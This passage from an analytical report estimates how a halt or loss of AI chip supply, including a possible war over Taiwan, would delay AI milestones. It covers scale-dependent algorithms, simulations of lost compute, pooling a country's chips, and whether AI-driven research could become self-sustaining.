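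The number of new ideas may fall less than this suggests. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Researchers limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, could still have developed half of them. If chip deliveries stopped, laboratories would still have far more compute than that.

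But half of the innovations may not account for half of the gain, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the progress came from a few changes. Barnett also measured the compute used to develop a method, which can be far less than the compute needed to benefit from it. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required to develop them doubled every year, so newer ideas may be harder to develop on a fixed stock of chips.

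Researchers can sometimes identify a scale-dependent method in small runs from the slope of its scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's advantage with models of under 30 million parameters. But extrapolating from small models can also mislead. Later work traced mistaken advice from Kaplan's group partly to the small models it had used. During a freeze, laboratories could test new methods up to today's frontier scale, but they would have to guess how those methods would behave beyond it.

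### How far the evidence reaches

The largest runs in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ calculations, judging by model size and the amount of text per parameter. Their estimate for 2023 extends the curves to 1.3 × 10²², nearly five orders of magnitude higher, and today's frontier runs are thousands of times larger still. Over such a range, a small error in slope can greatly change the estimate. When they revised the paper, they lowered their estimate of the total gain by 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×, although the scale-dependent share hardly changed (89% before, 88% after).

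The comparison also depends on how well they tuned the LSTM. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slopes, and developers have put far more effort into scaling transformers than LSTMs. Cunningham and colleagues call the case against a fixed multiplier conclusive. That seems fair for the switch from LSTMs to transformers at the sizes tested, but the 88% share depends on extrapolation.

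A larger gap is that the study covers only pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction leaves out the move to reasoning models, which an estimate they cite found was worth about ten times the pre-training compute. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward the successes, and small models trained this way seem to stop improving at a much lower level. But no experiment has measured how the gain changes with compute. Forethought adds that such an experiment would be hard to design, because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages and its main benefit may lie in unfamiliar tasks.

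Better data might even help a company with frozen compute more than one whose compute is growing. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that removing poor text from the training data helps small runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so if data accounts for most software progress, as Ho suspects, their results may have little bearing on most of the progress a freeze would affect.

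### When compute returns

Methods whose benefits grow with scale keep their value if researchers find them during a freeze. Forethought notes that a method worth 3× today might be worth 100× if researchers found it later and used it in much larger runs. A company could therefore come out of a shortage with methods that had shown little benefit, then gain from them once it could train at a larger scale.

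In the running example with s at one third, effective compute is 9 at the end of the freeze, compared with 27 if algorithms don't depend on scale. If the industry then recovered all its missing chips within a year, effective compute would reach 6,561 in both cases, the same as without the shock. That is a 729-fold rise in one year with scale dependence and a 243-fold rise without it, compared with a normal yearly rise of ninefold.

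Rebuilt factories could hardly deliver that many chips so quickly. If compute grew ninefold in the first year instead of the usual threefold, effective compute would rise 39-fold with scale dependence and 27-fold without. The rebound would also take longer if companies had to test and retune the stored algorithms before using them in their largest runs. In the appendix model of Cunningham and colleagues, stored algorithms help only to the extent that compute catches up with its old path, so the three years of research stay unused if chips only resume their old growth rate.

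## When the shock comes and how the surviving chips are used

The delay also depends on how far away the milestone was when the shock came and on who gets the surviving chips. A simulation published in July 2026 varies both to estimate how much time the United States or China would lose if a rival destroyed its computing power or cut off its chip supply.

### A simulation of lost chips

The author set the milestones, superhuman AI researchers and later superintelligence, at the levels of effective compute where the AI Futures Project expects them. The path without a shock comes from a forecast of world compute, divided between countries with the help of Epoch AI's data. China's share falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the shock, because the author expects tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access. The author then removed chips from this path and used the AI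 Futures Project's software model to estimate how much algorithmic progress would be lost as a result. This makes the simulation a mixed model, in which research needs both labour and compute.

A one-time loss of even 50–90% of a country's installed chips has very little effect on the milestone's date, because each year's deliveries are larger than the previous year's. At the growth rates of the running example, a country that lost 90% of its chips but still received every planned delivery would have 70% of its planned stock after one year and 97% after three.

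The largest delay from losing chip production is nearly ten times the largest delay from a single loss of installed chips. The delay is shorter if production is lost closer to the milestone, because by then the country already has most of the chips it needs. Losing both production and installed chips doesn't make the largest delay much longer, but the delay shrinks more slowly as the milestone gets closer, because a country that has lost its stock depends on new chips for longer.

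The longest delays come from continuing losses, in which a country loses 90% of its installed compute and then 90% of whatever it adds each month, while production is also down. Even then, the delay never exceeded three years if the shock came in the last year before superintelligence. The author's overall range for the delay is roughly one to five years.

The running example gives a similar range. If the factories make a tenth of the planned chips and nine tenths of the chips they make are lost, compute falls to about a hundredth of its planned level. If it then grows at the usual rate, the five-year milestone is delayed by 2.1 years under independent progress and 4.2 years under Jones's law with both exponents at 1.

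Two of the simulation's assumptions probably make its delays too short. The first is that algorithms are scale-independent, so a country with smaller training runs still gets the full benefit of every new method. The second is that a government keeps building data centres on the original schedule, whatever the cost. But the author expects an attack to frighten off private investors and insurers, so the government would have to replace their money as well as the chips.

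The simulation also relies on the guesses in the AI Futures Project's software model. If it multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency as that model does, its results could be wrong in either direction, as the work on a tenfold cut showed. The order of the scenarios is more reliable than the number of years, because the order depends mostly on how the chip stock grows.

### Turning customers away

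A developer that loses chips can protect its research by serving fewer customers. In the July simulation, customers use 37% of the leading developer's compute at first and about 9% later. At the initial share, a developer with 100,000 chips would use 37,000 to serve customers and 63,000 for research and training. If it lost 20,000 chips, it could keep all 63,000 on research and training by leaving only 17,000 for customers.

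That is 54% less computing power for customers, so at constant prices the company loses about 54% of its sales, or about 2.7% for each 1% of its chips lost. Once it has lost 37% of its chips, it has no customers left, and any further loss has to come out of research. The company would probably lose less revenue than this at first, because prices would rise in a shortage and it could drop its least profitable customers.

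A company might be able to afford this for a while. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers pay for most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. But investors expect revenue later, and a company that has sent its customers away may find it harder to raise more money. This would matter most when chip production recovered and the company needed to buy many chips at once.

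A company that keeps its experiment compute steady after the shock still has less than it would have had otherwise, because that compute would have tripled every year. Moving every chip that serves customers to research and training raises the compute for that work 1.6-fold. This is equal to only about five months of normal growth, and a company can do it only once.

### Pooling a country's chips

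A government could go further and give one developer the whole country's chips. In the July simulation, the leading developer receives nine tenths of the surviving compute in the month of the shock and nine tenths of all later additions, and uses all of it for research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from losing both chip production and installed chips. When only production is lost, the leader can end up with more compute than it would have had without the shock.

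The effect is so large because no single developer has much of the total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the leading American developer's share of world compute at 10–15%, rising to perhaps 15–20% in 2026–27. If the leader has 15% and uses 63% of that for research and training, those uses take 9.5% of the world's compute. Epoch AI's data suggest that about 72% of recent AI computing power is in the United States. Nine tenths of the US share is 65% of the world's compute, or 6.9 times what the leader was using for research and training. The country would have to lose about 85% of its chips before the leader had less compute for research and training than it started with.

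The table applies these figures to a three-year freeze in the running example, with the reallocation on the first day:

| Response to the freeze | Delay, independent progress | Delay, compute-dependent progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| Leader stops serving customers | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Leader also receives nine tenths of the country's chips | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

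A sevenfold increase equals about 1.8 years of normal growth. Under independent progress, AI would therefore reach any milestone less than 1.8 years away sooner with both the freeze and the pooling than with neither.

These figures overstate the gain from pooling. The leader would have seven times the compute but not seven times the researchers, unless its rivals' staff came too. If labour has a third of the weight in research, seven times the compute would make research only about 3.6 times as fast. The other developers would also lose most of their chips, and the leader would no longer benefit from what they discovered. Experiments can run on chips in many places, but a single training run is harder to spread across data centres with different hardware.

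A government worried about a rival could pool its country's chips even without a shock. If it would have done so anyway, pooling brings the milestone forward with or without the shock, and the shock causes the same delay as it would without pooling. Pooling shortens the delay only if the government does it because of the shock. The July simulation's author thinks this is quite likely after an attack.

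### Why a late shock can cost less time

Near the milestone, AI may be doing much of the research. A halt in chip deliveries would then have a different effect, because the existing chips would be running AI researchers that keep improving.

The table compares three cases, each with a three-year freeze that spares the installed chips. The first two columns of delays use the running example. The last column uses the earlier case in which AI does all the research and improves just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

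| Time left to the milestone when the freeze begins | Independent progress | Jones's law, no AI researchers | AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 year | 1.0 year | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 months | 0.5 years | 1.3 years | 0.3 years |

When AI does all the research, a freeze two years before the milestone delays it almost as much as it would under Jones's law alone. Algorithmic efficiency is growing only about threefold a year at that point, and the freeze prevents the acceleration that more chips would have brought. If the freeze comes six months before the milestone, most of that acceleration has already happened, and the existing chips are enough to reach the milestone in nine months instead of six.

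This may be why losing production has so little effect late in the July simulation. It also means a forecaster can't state the delay from a chip shock without saying how close AI was to the milestone.

Destroying installed chips slows progress more when it happens late, because the AI systems that run on them and do research are lost too. But a slowdown multiplies the time remaining, so it adds less delay when the milestone is close. A permanent tenfold cut in chips slows progress roughly sixfold, which would turn a remaining two months into about a year.

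### When AI progress can sustain itself

The last column of the table assumes much stronger feedback than AI seems to provide today. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far away such feedback is. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if algorithmic efficiency grows faster as it rises while human labour, compute and the other outside inputs stay fixed.

In this report's notation, let R be research effort, which combines human researchers, experiment compute and AI researchers. Let u be the percentage by which R rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and q the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. A 1% rise in efficiency then has two effects on the speed of research, dS/dt. It changes the speed by (1 − β)% directly, and it makes AI researchers better, which adds λ × u × q %. Growth accelerates if the two add up to more than 1%:

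(1 − β) + λ × u × q > 1.

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × u × q > 1.

On a steady path, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both rates to be threefold a year, so λ/β is 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, defined so that each additional point multiplies capability by the same amount. They estimate q at 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. The condition is then u > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

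They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort about 1.9-fold. It would have to rise threefold to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. AI already softens a chip freeze somewhat, then, but not enough to keep progress going at its old pace. The next table shows what this means if human labour and chips are both fixed, β is 1 and efficiency initially triples each year:

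| Strength of the feedback (1 is the threshold) | Growth in S over a three-year freeze | Time to the five-year milestone if the freeze never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI researchers) | 4.3-fold | 54,000 years |
| 0.56 (9% per point) | 7.7-fold | 250 years |
| 1 (15% per point) | 27-fold | 10 years |
| 1.2 (18% per point) | 217-fold | 4 years |

The exact numbers of centuries are not meaningful, but the jump between the second and third rows is important. At the threshold, algorithmic efficiency grows exactly as it does under independent progress, although research still depends on chips. Algorithms would then cushion a chip shock during the freeze, because the existing chips could support continued exponential progress. Above the threshold, even a permanent halt in chip production would not hold AI back for long.

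The delay could still be longer than independent progress implies. In the table of late shocks, AI research is exactly at the threshold, and a freeze two years before the milestone still delays it by 2.6 years rather than 1.5. Crossing the threshold removes the risk that progress stalls, but the delay is short only if the milestone is already near.

Crossing that threshold also doesn't protect against the loss of installed chips. If AI does all the research and is left with a tenth of the chips, every improvement takes ten times as long as it otherwise would, even if each still comes faster than the last. An acceleration that would have taken off in about four and a half years could take 45 years.

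### How firm the threshold is

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The fourfold productivity gain comes from a survey of Anthropic staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point. Research also needs experiments, so faster work on engineering tasks raises total research effort by less than the reported gains.

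But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the average over those nine would have been 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising and don't rule out AI crossing the threshold soon.

The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so much AI for internal coding, and that would push the threshold back up. AI could therefore plausibly be on either side of the threshold, though the better-documented inputs put it below.

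Even if AI crosses the threshold, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two algorithms whose compute requirements add together, where AI can improve only one. If each uses half the compute at first, cutting one's share to zero only doubles overall efficiency. During a freeze, research would speed up for a while and then stall because AI couldn't improve the other algorithm. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, in which case a milestone defined by broad ability would come no sooner.

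A freeze also removes one source of acceleration. Better AI normally earns more money, which pays for more chips, and those chips produce better AI. With no new chips for sale, that money can only bid up the price of existing ones or pay for data and staff.

### Estimates for a war over Taiwan

Published estimates for Taiwan are few and rough, and they rarely say what happens to algorithmic progress. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that most AI forecasts leave out the possibility of a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. Its author cites prediction-market odds of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, and thinks the 22% figure may be slightly high. The post doesn't estimate the delay to AI or assume anything about algorithmic progress, and its author asks for someone to model the question properly.

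It does cite two estimates of the damage to chip production. In one, other manufacturers catch up with TSMC in 20 months, while in the other, world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. If we treat each as a complete freeze in the running example, the first delays the five-year milestone by 10 months under independent progress and 20 months under Jones's law. The second delays it by 5 years under independent progress and 15 years under Jones's law. The choice of damage estimate therefore affects the delay more here than the choice of assumption about algorithms, though each choice increases the effect of the other.

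Forecasters who reason directly from the supply chain tend to expect a delay of a few years. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, redesign its chips for Samsung's process and fix early manufacturing problems, and Samsung would need new factories to meet the demand. These forecasters don't mention algorithms, but they treat years without chips as years without progress, which is close to assuming that algorithmic progress depends on compute. If algorithms kept improving regardless of compute, the same disruption would cause roughly half the delay at the running example's growth rates.

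The date of the war matters here too, because AI companies can't replace TSMC's lost output by moving to Samsung if they're already buying most of what Samsung makes by then.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* starts from AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems that can transform research arrive in November 2027, 30 months after May 2025. The leading American company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year until the invasion, which cuts its supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. The government may respond by giving the company its rivals' compute, which multiplies the company's compute by 2.5.

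The post has no separate term for algorithms, so they cannot improve independently of compute. In one version, total progress is proportional to compute, on the grounds that AIs will do the research and their number depends on chips. In the other, it is proportional to the square root of compute, because algorithms and compute have each supplied about half of past progress. Neither version makes ideas harder to find as research advances.

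The author mainly wanted to know whether the American company would keep its lead over a Chinese one, but the equations also imply a delay. Suppose the invasion comes in November 2026, a year before the milestone, and cuts the supply of new chips 18-fold. The American company then reaches the same total progress about eight months late in the first version and just under four months late in the second. If it gets its rivals' compute, it gets there about three months early in the first version and two in the second.

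Those delays are short largely because the milestone was so close. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, some of the forecasters behind AI 2027 have since moved their median dates for superintelligence into the 2030s. If they are right, a war in the next few years would come well before the milestone, which is when losing chip production delays it most.

The July 2026 simulation also covers this case, since a war could stop production in Taiwan while leaving American data centres untouched. In the simulation, algorithmic progress depends on both labour and compute, and the delay is substantial if the loss comes early and the chips stay divided among companies as they are now. But its author warns that a blockade could prompt the American government to pool the country's chips, leaving the leading developer with more compute than it would have had without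 the blockade.
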